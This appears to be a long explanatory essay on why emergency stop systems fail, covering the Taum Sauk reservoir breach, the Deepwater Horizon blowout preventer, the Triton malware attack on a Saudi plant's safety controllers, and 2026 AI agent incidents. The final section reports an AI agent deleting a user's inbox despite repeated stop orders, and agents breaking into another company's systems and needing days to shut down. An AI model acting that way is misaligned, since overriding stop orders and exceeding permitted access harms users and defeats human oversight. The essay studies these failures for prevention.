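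The first pump shut down automatically at 4:39 a.m. At about 5:07 the recorded level began to rise more slowly, which the panel took as a sign that water had started to spill over panel 72. At 5:15 an operator at the remote control centre stopped the second pump by hand, as instructed, with the reading at 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic shutdown setting of 1,594 feet. The water was actually at about 1,597.6 feet, and the embankment gave way at about the same moment.

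Raising the probes was the change that mattered most, and it was enough by itself to defeat the backup. Had the probes still hung at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, they would have stopped the pump at about 1,596.3 feet, some eight inches below the top of the lowest panel, even with the 60-second delay and the rule that both must be wet. At their final heights, even if either probe could have stopped the pump at once, the Hi probe would have acted at 1,597.4 feet, with water already about five inches above the lowest panel. Even at the heights on the December 2004 drawing, the probes would have stopped the pump only about a quarter of an inch below the top of panel 72, and only in calm water.

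### What it costs to require both probes

Even with the probes at the right height, the change of logic would have made the backup much less reliable, though it did not determine the outcome. Engineers call the rule for combining several sensors voting logic. Its effect depends on λ, the rate at which a probe develops latent failures, and T, the time between proof tests.

If a probe fails at rate λ and is tested at intervals of T, the chance that it has failed rises from close to zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, with an average of λT/2. If both probes must act to trigger the stop, a fault in either one blocks it, and the average chance of a blocked stop doubles to λT.

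If either probe alone can trigger the stop, the stop fails only when both probes have failed. A share β of failures have a common cause, such as a lightning strike, that disables both probes. The rest occur separately in each probe at the rate (1−β)λ. At a time t after the last test, the chance that both probes have failed separately is about ((1−β)λt)². Because t² averages T²/3 over the test interval T, separate failures add ((1−β)λT)²/3 to the average chance that the stop fails. Common causes add βλT/2, as for a single device.

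Suppose λT is 0.02 and β is 0.1. The last row of the table adds a common compromise in which any two of three probes can stop the pumps.

| Arrangement | Average chance of failure on demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | λT/2 | 0.01 |
| Two probes, both needed | λT | 0.02 |
| Two probes, either enough | ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 | 0.0011 |
| Three probes, any two enough | ((1−β)λT)² + βλT/2 | 0.0013 |

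The shutdown is about 18 times as likely to fail when it requires both probes as when either is enough, and twice as likely as with a single probe. The exact failure probability with two required probes is slightly below 0.02, because a common-cause failure disables both probes but counts only once. When either probe is enough, common causes account for 0.0010 of the 0.0011 failure probability.

Requiring both probes to signal prevents one false signal from stopping the pumps. If each probe gave a false signal on one day in 100, independently of the other, the pumps would stop needlessly on about two days in 100 under the original logic and on one in 10,000 under the new one. Using three probes and requiring signals from any two also protects against a single false signal, and in the example this arrangement fails about one-fifteenth as often as two probes that must agree.

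These calculations cover only probes that break. The probes at Taum Sauk worked but hung too high, so the probability that they would fail to prevent an overflow at panel 72 was 1, whatever the values of λ, T and β and whichever voting rule the program applied.

Running the same test more often would not have helped either. When the system was new, AmerenUE put the probes in water and confirmed that the shutdown signal and alarm worked. On 15 February 2005 contractors lowered both probes into the reservoir and set off the alarm again. A working probe passes this test no matter how high it normally hangs. To find the error, someone would have had to compare the probes' heights with the survey of the wall, or raise the water to the intended shutdown level and see whether the pumps stopped.

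### How investigators ruled out other causes

After the breach, engineers tested the probes and their relays in clear and muddy water, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and with ice on the probes. The probes and relays worked in every test. One of the pressure sensors was sensitive to temperature, but it read too high in cold water, which would have stopped the pumps early. The programming error of September 2005 affected only Unit 2, which had already shut down at 4:39.

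The remaining explanation was the height of the probes. Hendron and colleagues used erosion marks, the power station gauge and the slower rise in the final minutes to estimate that the water peaked between about 1,597.4 and 1,597.9 feet. The Hi-Hi probe hung within this range, at about 1,597.7 feet, so the estimates alone do not prove that it stayed dry. The panel also relied on the lack of any shutdown or alarm, which is fair evidence only because the tests showed that a wet probe would have worked. Either way, the backup was too high to prevent an overflow, because both probes were above panel 72.

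AmerenUE employees removed the probes on the day of the collapse. Leonard reported that James Alexander, Missouri's dam safety chief, objected that officials might never know how the probes had been set that morning. The measurement of 30 September largely resolves this concern, because it predates the breach and matches the heights found afterwards. Ameren, the parent company, said employees had moved the probes to find out what caused the breach and denied any criminal tampering. The Missouri commission's chairman, Jeff Davis, also saw nothing malicious in their actions.

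### Where the investigators placed responsibility

RIZZO called instrumentation failure the primary contributing cause and human error the secondary one. The two are hard to separate, since the pressure sensors came loose because people had substituted unlocked turnbuckles, and the probes failed to act only because people had moved them. The firm judged that operators had followed the procedures AmerenUE gave them. It criticised the company for making one superintendent responsible for both power production and dam safety, and for not telling the technicians who inspected the reservoir that it needed two feet of margin.

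The federal panel kept to technical causes and wrote that when and why someone raised the probes was interesting but did not affect its analysis. It focused more on the dam, which stored water against a wall on top of loose, easily eroded rock. Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir of the same period that also lacked a spillway, overflowed during pumping and survived, probably because its builders had used clean, compacted rock. A sound embankment might have given Taum Sauk's operators time to recover from the failed shutdown.

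The Missouri commission's staff wrote in October 2007 that the collapse "was a management failure" and that employees had not shared crucial information. Pierie's testimony supported them. He said that employees and contractors had adjusted the probes without leaving any record, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Engineer acknowledges removing probes after reservoir collapse*. The person who changed the controllers' program also decided how much to test it, and no formal procedure required anyone else to check.

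A reviewer could have caught the critical change without understanding the program. AmerenUE had the height of panel 72 in its field notes from November 2004, before anyone raised the probes. RIZZO recommended that engineers document the purpose of each protective device and check any change against it. Under that rule, anyone changing the system to reduce false stops would have had to show that the pumps would still stop before the water reached the top of the lowest panel.

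AmerenUE replied that five earlier investigations had already analysed everything the staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission had found. The commission formally received the staff's report in December 2007, with one commissioner dissenting in part. The company submitted a plan to carry out the recommendations in March 2008, and the commission closed the case later that month.

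## The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer: a dead-man system with hidden faults

The Taum Sauk probes passed their tests because nobody tested them at the height where they hung. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had a more elaborate backup, with two control pods on the sea floor and two computers in each, but it also had unnoticed faults. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. An automatic system should then have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well, but the well was still flowing in July.

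The main accounts of this failure come from *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), which the US government commissioned from the Norwegian engineering company Det Norske Veritas; *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board; and Carl Barbier, the federal judge who heard the liability case in New Orleans. All three agree that the cutting blades closed only partway because the pipe was off centre, but they differ on when the pipe moved, and therefore on whether better maintenance could have sealed the well.

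### The preventer and its dead-man function

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of the well, with the drill pipe running down through it. Annular preventers (thick rubber rings) and pipe rams (pairs of sliding blocks) seal the space around the pipe. On the Deepwater Horizon's preventer, only the blind shear ram could both cut the pipe and seal the well. A stronger casing shear ram could cut thicker pipe but could not seal the well.

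The crew normally operated the preventer from panels on the rig. Cables carried each command to the blue and yellow pods. There, current flowing through coils opened solenoid valves, which released pressurised fluid to move the rams.

The dead-man function covered the case in which the rig could no longer send commands. Once the crew had armed it, the computers in each pod monitored three conditions:

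1. loss of electrical power and communication from the rig
2. loss of communication with the other pod
3. loss of hydraulic pressure from the rig

If all three occurred, each computer would switch to its own 9-volt battery and open the valves using a 27-volt battery it shared with the other computer in its pod. Fluid stored in pressurised bottles on the preventer would then close the blind shear ram. Any one of the four computers was supposed to be enough to trigger this. But each pod depended on its single 27-volt battery, and both pods operated the same ram.

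### The crew's attempts to stop the flow

At about 9:43 p.m. the crew closed an annular preventer, which failed to seal. At about 9:47 they closed at least one pipe ram, which did seal. By then a large amount of gas was above the preventer, and the gas exploded at 9:49.

A few minutes later someone pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig from the well. The button did nothing because the explosions had destroyed the cables, and nobody had decided to disconnect while it still worked. Barbier found that a properly trained captain would have used the button by 9:48 at the latest, and that this captain did not because he believed he lacked the authority. In a 2009 letter, Transocean, the rig's owner, had put him in charge during emergencies but said that well control operations did not count as emergencies.

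The loss of the cables and hydraulic line met the conditions for the dead-man function. All parties at the trial agreed on that.

### The blue pod's run-down battery

The blue pod could not act because its 27-volt battery was too weak to open the valves. Tests after the accident found the battery depleted. The judge and the Safety Board both concluded that it had already run down by 20 April, but they gave different explanations for why.

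Barbier blamed maintenance. Transocean had not changed the battery since November 2007, although its policy was to change such batteries every year. In February 2010 a supervisor on the rig tried to check the charge but could not read it while the pod was on the well.

*Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), by the Safety Board's contractor Engineering Services, traces the fault to missing or disconnected wires that made one blue-pod computer register a loss of power and communication from the rig. The computer would therefore have connected the 27-volt battery to its pressure sensors and left it connected. If this began when the preventer went into the water on 8 February, the battery had ten weeks to drain.

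The pod's 9-volt batteries support this explanation, because they still held a usable charge even though they were also past their recommended life and had probably done more work. If Engineering Services is right, a new 27-volt battery could have passed a voltage check on deck and then drained on the sea floor. But the pod appears to have passed the manufacturer's test after an overhaul in 2007, and the firm could not explain how. Nobody ran tests to determine when or how the wires came to be in that condition.

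### The yellow pod and the faults that may have cancelled out

In the yellow pod, the fault was in the solenoid valve that sent high-pressure fluid to the blind shear ram. The valve had two coils, one for each computer, and either coil could open it alone. Someone had reversed the wiring of one coil, so when both received current, their magnetic fields opposed each other and the valve stayed shut.

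| Coil wiring | Both 9-volt batteries work | One 9-volt battery is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valve opens | Valve opens |
| One coil reversed | Valve stays shut | Valve opens |

With the reversed coil, the pod could work only if one of its batteries failed. The Safety Board argued that this probably happened on 20 April. In its account, one 9-volt battery was too weak to run its computer, so the other computer's coil opened the valve unopposed and the ram began to close.

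The argument started with puzzling results from tests of the recovered preventer at a NASA site in New Orleans in the winter of 2010–11. A replacement valve in the yellow pod opened about 20 seconds into the dead-man test and closed about 30 seconds later. With the original valve, Det Norske Veritas recorded pressure only from 43 to 50 seconds. In two further runs the original valve opened without the delay. According to the Safety Board, the coils opposed each other until one battery failed at 43 seconds, so the valve opened only for the last seven seconds of its cycle. In the later runs that battery was dead from the start.

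Further tests in 2011 made this explanation much stronger. Engineers took the valve apart and confirmed the reversed coil. They also found that they had misunderstood their portable test units. The setting they thought powered one coil powered both, and the setting they thought powered both powered only one. After this correction, all but one of the valve's earlier results made sense. The Safety Board then reversed a coil in a similar valve. That valve stayed shut with both coils powered and opened when the engineers cut the power to one.

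These experiments show how the two faults could cancel out, but not that they did so on the night of the accident. Whether they did depends on the charge in one small battery, which nobody measured properly until months later. The Safety Board reasoned that a battery that barely worked at 21°C in New Orleans would probably fail on the sea floor, where the water was about 2°C. But heat from the electronics may have kept the module at about 16°C, which would make the temperature difference smaller.

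A test in early May 2010 also complicates the argument. Engineers raised the yellow pod to a ship with the original valve still in it, and the dead-man sequence failed to complete. This suggests that both coils had power then, little more than two weeks after the explosion. The result does not refute the Safety Board's theory, because the battery would have been warmer on deck, but the theory holds only if the cold underwater made the difference.

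Engineering Services also considered whether the ram could have moved with both batteries working. If the two computers were out of step by more than a quarter of a second, the valve could have opened in short pulses, perhaps enough to dent the pipe. The firm thought this less likely than a dead battery.

### Why routine tests missed the faults

Before the accident, neither US regulations nor industry practice required anyone to test the dead-man function. Transocean's handbook did, but a senior supervisor said nobody had tested it in eight years.

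Crews regularly tested the blind shear ram, but through a low-pressure circuit meant for closing it when no pipe was in the way. The dead-man function used a separate high-pressure circuit, which included the miswired valve. A weekly test could therefore close the ram without using the high-pressure circuit needed in an emergency.

Testing the whole dead-man function would not have been enough either. The rig's controls could not test the four computers separately, so, as Engineering Services pointed out, the test would pass even if three were useless. A pass would show that at least one computer worked, but not how many. Suppose each computer and its supporting parts have a 10% chance of a hidden fault, independently of the others. The test fails only if all four are faulty, a 1 in 10,000 chance, but the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

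The manufacturer, Cameron, had a better procedure at its factory, where it tested each computer separately and removed power and hydraulic pressure in both orders. The order matters because the faulty blue pod already registered a loss of power. Removing hydraulic pressure first would have triggered it immediately, while the result of removing power first could have looked normal.

The reversed coil, by contrast, could be detected only by powering both coils together. Each coil could open the valve by itself, so testing the computers one at a time would not reveal the fault. Cameron's and Transocean's instructions for rebuilt valves included the combined test, but the Safety Board found no record that anyone had carried it out on this valve. Redundant parts therefore need testing both separately and together, under the conditions of a real emergency.

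After the accident, US regulators required tests of dead-man systems, and a new industry standard described how to run them. In 2014 the Safety Board warned that a preventer with the same faults could still pass, because the standard did not require a separate test of each computer. Det Norske Veritas had recommended in 2011 that the industry study common-cause failures of backup controls.

### How the pipe got past the blades

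Claims Journal (2011) quotes Det Norske Veritas's conclusion that the cutting ram could not close because part of the drill pipe had become "trapped between the ram blocks". Det Norske Veritas's revised model showed a 2.8-inch gap between the blocks.

The blades did not reach across the whole bore, which was 18¾ inches wide. The V-shaped upper blade was only 15¼ inches wide, which left about 1¾ inches uncovered on each side. A pipe in the middle would have met both blades, but this 5½-inch pipe lay against the side, partly beyond them, so the ram squeezed some of it instead of cutting it.

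Investigators disagreed about what had pushed the pipe out of place. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *DNV* (2011) reports Det Norske Veritas's theory that the pipe buckled as soon as the well began to flow, long before the explosion. The theory attributes the buckling to the position of a tool joint, the thick threaded end of a section of pipe. McCulley's *Macondo under the microscope* likewise describes the company's finding that pressure from the flowing well forced the pipe out of place.

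The Safety Board calculated that the flow alone could not have bent the pipe. It proposed a mechanism called effective compression, which combines the force on the ends of the pipe with the pressures inside and outside it:

effective compression = end compression + (inside pressure × inside area) − (outside pressure × outside area)

No pipe is perfectly straight. Where it curves slightly, the wall on the outside of the curve is longer, so pressure inside the pipe pushes harder on that side and bends it further. If the pipe's inside cross-section is 17 square inches, for example, each extra 1,000 pounds per square inch of internal pressure has the same buckling effect as 17,000 pounds pressing on the ends.

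According to the Safety Board, the crew created this pressure difference when they closed the pipe rams at 9:47. The rams held back the well's pressure around the pipe, but pressure inside the pipe still reached the section that the blind shear ram had to cut. Outside that section, the pressure was falling as fluid escaped onto the rig. By this account, closing the pipe rams briefly controlled the well but also bent the pipe out of the blind shear ram's reach.

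BP's expert at the trial proposed a later cause for the buckling. About 30 minutes after the explosions, heavy lifting equipment fell inside the rig's derrick and could have pushed the pipe down. The Safety Board thought this was unlikely but could not rule it out. The pipe would have buckled instead of sliding down only if the closed pipe rams gripped it hard enough to support about 178,000 pounds. Anecdotal field experience suggested they could support only 10,000 to 30,000 pounds, and neither BP nor Cameron supplied data that could settle the question.

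### When the ram closed, and what the judge found

The ram could have closed on two occasions. The first was just after the explosions on 20 April, through the dead-man function. The second was at 7:48 a.m. on 22 April, when an underwater robot triggered the autoshear by cutting a pin on the preventer. The autoshear is a hydraulic backup that closes the same ram if the upper part of the preventer breaks away.

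| Account | When the ram first closed | The pipe just after the explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Board | Most likely 20 April | Buckled by the pressure difference |
| Greg Childs, for Transocean | 20 April | Buckled by force from below |
| Glen Stevick, for Halliburton, the cement contractor | 22 April | Buckled by the flow |
| Rory Davis, for the US government | 22 April | Not yet forced off centre |
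| Judge Barbier | 22 April | Probably centred |

Judge Barbier dismissed the claims against Cameron during the trial, which ran from February to April 2013, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BP Bears Brunt of Liability for Macondo Spill and Accompanying Statutory Liability* (2014). In September 2014 he ruled that poor maintenance had disabled both pods on 20 April. He did not believe Childs's explanation that the blue battery still had enough charge and that the yellow valve had worked despite its wiring. He also found it more likely than not that the ram would have sealed the well if the dead-man function had fired. He did not decide why the pipe was off centre two days later, because any of the explanations would account for the failed cut.

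The Safety Board reached Childs's date by different reasoning, accepting that the blue pod was dead and that the valve could not work with both coils powered. On the pods, it disagreed with Judge Barbier mainly about the yellow pod's weak battery. Barbier relied on tests in which the other batteries appeared sufficiently charged. Three months before his ruling, the Safety Board had pointed out that a battery can recover some voltage at rest, and that the earlier tests had used no load or an unrealistic one. The yellow pod's weak battery failed under a realistic load in 2011.

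The Safety Board had the better test on that point, but it measured the battery a year after the explosion. Video from 22 April supports the view that the ram moved when the robot cut the pin, but does not rule out earlier movement. The examinations established that the wiring was faulty, that the blue pod could not act, and where the pipe was when the blades met it. No test could determine the battery's charge or the pipe's position at 9:49 on the night of the explosion. The Safety Board called its account the most likely one but said the evidence did not rule out all the others.

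The difference matters for prevention. A charged battery or a correctly wired valve would probably have stopped the spill if Barbier was right. But if the Safety Board was right, the ram failed even though the command reached it, so four perfect computers would have made no difference. The partly closed blades would also have punctured the pipe and restarted a flow that the pipe rams had stopped minutes earlier.

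### A ram that could not cut in every condition

For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch pipe, which Cameron's 2007 guidance put beyond the blind shear ram's reliable cutting ability. Emails show that at least one senior supervisor knew of this limit. The ram had cut 6⅝-inch pipe once, in 2003, but that did not establish that it could do so reliably. Transocean had a workaround in which the casing shear ram cut the pipe first and the blind shear ram then sealed the empty bore. The crew could do this from the rig, but the dead-man function could not, because it was programmed to close only the blind shear ram.

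On 20 April the thinner, 5½-inch pipe was in place. The Safety Board calculated that if the annular preventer had sealed as intended, the trapped well pressure would probably have prevented the ram from cutting even this pipe when centred. Engineers had assumed that the annular preventer would be open when they calculated the force the ram needed. Each device could therefore look adequate on its own, even though a successful seal by the annular preventer made the ram less likely to work.

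Crews cannot find such limits by cutting pipe every week, because cutting can damage the ram. A Norwegian guideline requires the functions that seal a well to fail less than once in 100 uses, but it sets no such figure for cutting and sealing. Companies therefore must rely on factory tests and calculations, which need to cover bent, off-centre pipe under pressure. After Det Norske Veritas published its findings, gCaptain reported that new US rules increased the testing of preventers but did not require tests on bent or off-centre pipe. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, said companies were confident that existing preventers were adequate. Tests on straight, centred pipe could not justify that confidence, because the Macondo ram had failed on bent, off-centre pipe.

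## The 2017 attack on a Saudi plant's safety controllers

Intruders deliberately attacked the emergency shutdown system at the Petro Rabigh refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, whereas nobody set out to disable the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer. In 2017 the intruders installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers that were supposed to stop the plant before an explosion or gas release. The plant shut itself down in June, and engineers restarted it without knowing that anyone had broken in. It shut itself down again in August, and the attack caused no physical damage.

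### A separate controller for emergencies

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down when a reading crosses a limit. For example, if the pressure in a heated vessel rises too high, the safety controller closes the fuel valve, whatever the ordinary control system commands. Engineers choose the limits after studying what could go wrong in that plant.

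The international standard IEC 61508 covers the design of electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers their use in the process industries. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis of the attack by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that safety controllers have error-correcting memory and redundant parts, and that their design favours stopping safely over continuing to run. If all the main processors fail, the cards that drive the valves can still move them to a safe state.

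Petro Rabigh used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers to protect, among other things, the plant's burner management system. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result in every cycle. Suppose the pressure limit is 50 bar and the true pressure is 52, but a flipped bit makes one processor calculate 20. The other two vote for a shutdown, so the controller shuts the process down and takes the processor that disagreed out of service. This is the two-out-of-three rule that Taum Sauk's level probes lacked. Schneider Electric's *Why triple modular redundancy matters in safety systems* (2022) states that the voting and diagnostics leave "no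 single points of failure". That is reasonable for broken parts, but a fault in the shared program would affect all three processors.

### Connected networks and a key in the wrong position

The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which attributes the breach to a poorly configured firewall. Other investigators suspect that the breach happened years earlier. From the office network, the intruders reached the plant's control network and then the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

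Many plants connect their safety and control systems to one network. Dragos points out that this saves wiring and lets operators see the safety system's data on their ordinary screens, but it also lets an intruder on the control network attack the safety controllers directly.

The one remaining barrier was a switch on the controller that staff turn with a physical key. *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010), a filing by Invensys, which then made the controllers, describes the switch's four positions on the nuclear version of the equipment.

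| Key position | Effect |
|---|---|
| RUN | Normal operation; outside computers can only read data |
| REMOTE | As RUN, but outside computers can also change selected values |
| PROGRAM | Engineers can load a new program |
| STOP | The program stops running |

Staff should normally turn the controller's key to RUN, remove it and store it securely. At Petro Rabigh, they had left it at PROGRAM while the plant was running. The energy publication E&E News reported that the intruders could overwrite only controllers left in that position. Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric Offers Additional Details on Triton Malware* quotes Schneider's security bulletin as saying that a correctly set key would have kept the malware out.

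The plant's practices let the intruders in, and flaws in the safety controller then gave them more control. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, describes two vulnerabilities that Schneider Electric and US officials found in the controller's firmware, its built-in software. Before these were found, Dragos's first analysis had said that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's equipment.

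### Why the plant restarted in June

On a Saturday evening in early June, when few engineers were at work, one controller shut down part of the plant. Everything seemed normal, so the staff suspected the controller itself. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the refinery was running again after seven days.

Gutmanis later said that Schneider Electric had checked the controller's logs and mechanics, blamed a mechanical failure and neglected to investigate the rest of the plant. But Schneider Electric told Dark Reading that it was not on site to review the controllers. According to the company, the plant removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. The loss of power cleared their memory, so the laboratory could test only whether they performed their safety function. It found no fault and returned them.

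The two accounts conflict on who examined the equipment at the plant and whether anyone found a fault, but in both, the engineers tested whether the controller worked. That test could not explain why a working controller had stopped a refinery. Schneider Electric's marketing material mentions a customer whose 70-plus Triconex systems, some over 30 years old, had never had a needless shutdown. This is one customer's story rather than a measured failure rate, but if needless shutdowns are anywhere near that rare, a clean test result should have made the engineers more suspicious of an outside cause.

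The people examining the controller were not looking at the network, which held some of the evidence. The plant's antivirus software had flagged an attack tool, and someone had opened remote sessions from the office network to the engineering workstations. Engineering teams normally own the safety controllers, while a security team watches for intruders. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX said that neither side at the plant was clearly responsible for checking that the protections worked.

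Waiting was also expensive, since the company sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $25 million a day. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the ten-day shutdown in August cost about $938,000 in revenue, which seems low by comparison unless much of the complex kept running.

As with the Camry, cutting the power had erased memory that might have revealed the cause. Schneider Electric's Gary Williams later advised plants to isolate suspect equipment by disconnecting its cables without turning it off, which he compared to "putting police tape around a compromised area" (Control Global, *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery*, 2018). The restart gave the intruders two more months in the network, during which they ran their programs several times.

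### The shutdown that exposed the malware

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August the safety system stopped the plant again. According to Idaho National Laboratory, six controllers began a shutdown after the program code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems acted and that at least six controllers were infected. The control room staff saw nothing wrong with the process.

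Random faults don't easily explain several controllers stopping together. If each of six controllers shut down needlessly once in ten years, independently of the others, two of them would do so within the same clock hour about once in 58,000 years. The staff therefore had much better reason than in June to look for a common cause. Investigators from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company that part-owned the plant, found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and then found the malware.

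The plant resumed operations on 14 August, again before anyone fully understood what had happened. Idaho National Laboratory dates that understanding to November. The investigators could no longer trust the safety systems. Gutmanis found working at the restarted plant nerve-racking, according to WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World's "Most Murderous" Malware* (2019). Meanwhile, the intruders tried to keep their access. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

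### What the intruders wanted

In March 2022 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* summarises the charges. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to disable the safety system while it appeared to work normally, and that a fault in the malware caused both shutdowns. They also allege that the group tried and failed to break into a US company with similar refineries in 2018. The indictment is only an accusation, and it did not name the Saudi plant, but Hart Energy reported that others had already identified it as Petro Rabigh.

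Williams said in 2018 that Schneider Electric still did not know the purpose of the attack. Dragos had judged a plant shutdown the most likely use of such malware, because causing physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the process and its other protections. But if the intruders only wanted to stop the plant, they had already done so in June. They kept working quietly for the next two months, which fits better with the prosecutors' account or with a plan to keep their access for later.

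A disabled safety system does no harm while the process runs normally. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes ICS-CERT's warning that Triton could be very damaging "when combined with malware that impacts the process in tandem". Without that second attack, the malware would have been a deliberately created latent failure.

### Independence from faults and from an intruder

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two are unrelated, the pressure rises without protection about once in 10,000 years. An intruder who controls both the safety system and the ordinary control system can disable the safety system and then raise the pressure, so multiplying the two rates no longer gives the risk. At Petro Rabigh the intruders had reached both systems.

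Voting has the same limit. Using separate processors can keep a burnt-out chip in one from affecting the others, but if someone loads the same altered program into all three, their votes will still match.

Gutmanis thought the plant had been lucky. Williams called it fortunate that the attack had hit a controller that could detect the problem. The controllers did detect it, and a less careful design might have kept running. According to the FBI, however, the anomaly they detected was caused by bugs in the malware. Unlike a random fault, the intruders could correct their mistakes after failing a check, and the June restart gave them two months to do so.

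The key switch's protection against hardware faults can still leave a gap for an intruder. The switch has three electrical sections, one for each processor, and the processors vote on the key's position. Invensys says this protects against any single hardware fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* calls the switch a "physical interlock". But software reads the position and refuses the changes, and Triton altered the controllers' firmware in memory. If an intruder has altered the software that enforces the key, turning it back to RUN does not guarantee that the changes will be refused. A switch that physically disconnected the programming cable would not depend on that software.

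The same document records how some protections came to rely on people. The regulator had written that plants prevented the programming workstation from being connected during operation, and Invensys asked it to write instead that plants controlled this through their own procedures. Invensys also asked it to clarify that plants would have to program a control room alarm for the key themselves, because the controller did not provide one. The regulator accepted both changes. They concerned nuclear plants, but a refinery that relies on procedures has the same weakness if its staff leave the key in the wrong position.

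Protecting a stop path from an actor that can search for it, whether a human intruder or an AI agent, requires barriers that redundancy does not provide. Since the 2017 attack, some AI agents have reached the systems meant to contain them.

| Barrier | What it requires | What happened at Petro Rabigh |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Other computers cannot send commands to the safety controllers | Intruders crossed from the office network to the safety workstation |
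| Separate credentials | Logins from other systems do not work on the safety system | Stolen administrator logins helped them to get there |
| Physical barrier to change | Someone at the controller must permit each change | The key was already at PROGRAM |

Dragos notes two drawbacks to these barriers. With the workstation behind a firewall, an engineer must walk to it to change the safety program, and a completely separate network keeps useful sensor data from the ordinary controls. The walk seems a minor inconvenience, since safety programs should change rarely. A gateway that only carries data out of the safety network preserves most of the benefit of sharing that data.

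### Changes in products and guidance

In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a version of the controller that fixed the vulnerability. Its newer Tricon CX model, from version 11.4, complies with IEC 62443, the security standard for industrial control systems. Dragos had reported that newer controllers dropped the built-in accounts that owners could not remove from older ones, and required the controller and workstation to verify each other's identity.

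There is less evidence that the standards changed. Schneider Electric's *Maximize the resiliance of your EcoStruxure Triconex Safety Systems* tells plants to combine IEC 61511 for safety with IEC 62443 for security, but it cites editions from 2016 and 2013, before the attack. In 2018, Williams hoped that future standards would include lessons from the attack.

ICS-CERT repeated the manufacturer's advice to isolate the safety network, lock the controllers in cabinets, display an alarm whenever the key is at PROGRAM and never leave it there. In March 2022 the FBI gave similar advice for most makes of safety system. It also recommended one-way gateways for data, formal approval of changes to the key's position and regular audits of the physical keys. It warned that older versions of the controller were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack.

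## Two AI agent incidents of 2026: a deleted inbox and the Hugging Face intrusion

In two incidents in 2026, people had to stop AI agents that they or their own company had started, whereas the shutdown system at Petro Rabigh had to withstand outside intruders. In February, an agent kept deleting its user's email while she ordered it to stop. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI took ten days from the alert that prompted its response to shut down the last copy it found of the main model family involved.

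### Stop orders in the chat

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and can direct through a messaging app. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini. It had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, so she asked it to look through her real one and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

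The agent started deleting emails without Yue's approval. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands between her messages. Notes in the commands describe a plan to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and to continue until all the old mail was gone.

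Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she stopped it there by killing all the relevant processes. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. If the commands only moved mail to the trash, Yue may have been able to recover much of it.

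Orders typed into the chat work only if the harness passes them to the model and the model obeys. The harness may have held the orders until the agent finished its current series of tool calls, as some harnesses do, or the model may have received them and requested the next command anyway. The screenshot is consistent with both explanations.

Killing the processes avoided both problems, but Yue could do it only at the computer, so the stop latency included the time she took to run there. In one visible command, the agent requested up to 20 emails at a time. If it trashed 20 every ten seconds, for example, it would have removed 360 in the three minutes between Yue's first question and her last visible order.

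### How compaction can remove an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Every email the agent reads adds to this text. When the text approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and each email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 100 emails needs 50,000 tokens and fits. An inbox of 10,000 needs 5 million, 25 times the limit, so the harness has to compact the conversation repeatedly. Yue's condition was a few words near the beginning. If a summary kept the task of clearing out old mail but dropped that condition, it would be missing from every later request.

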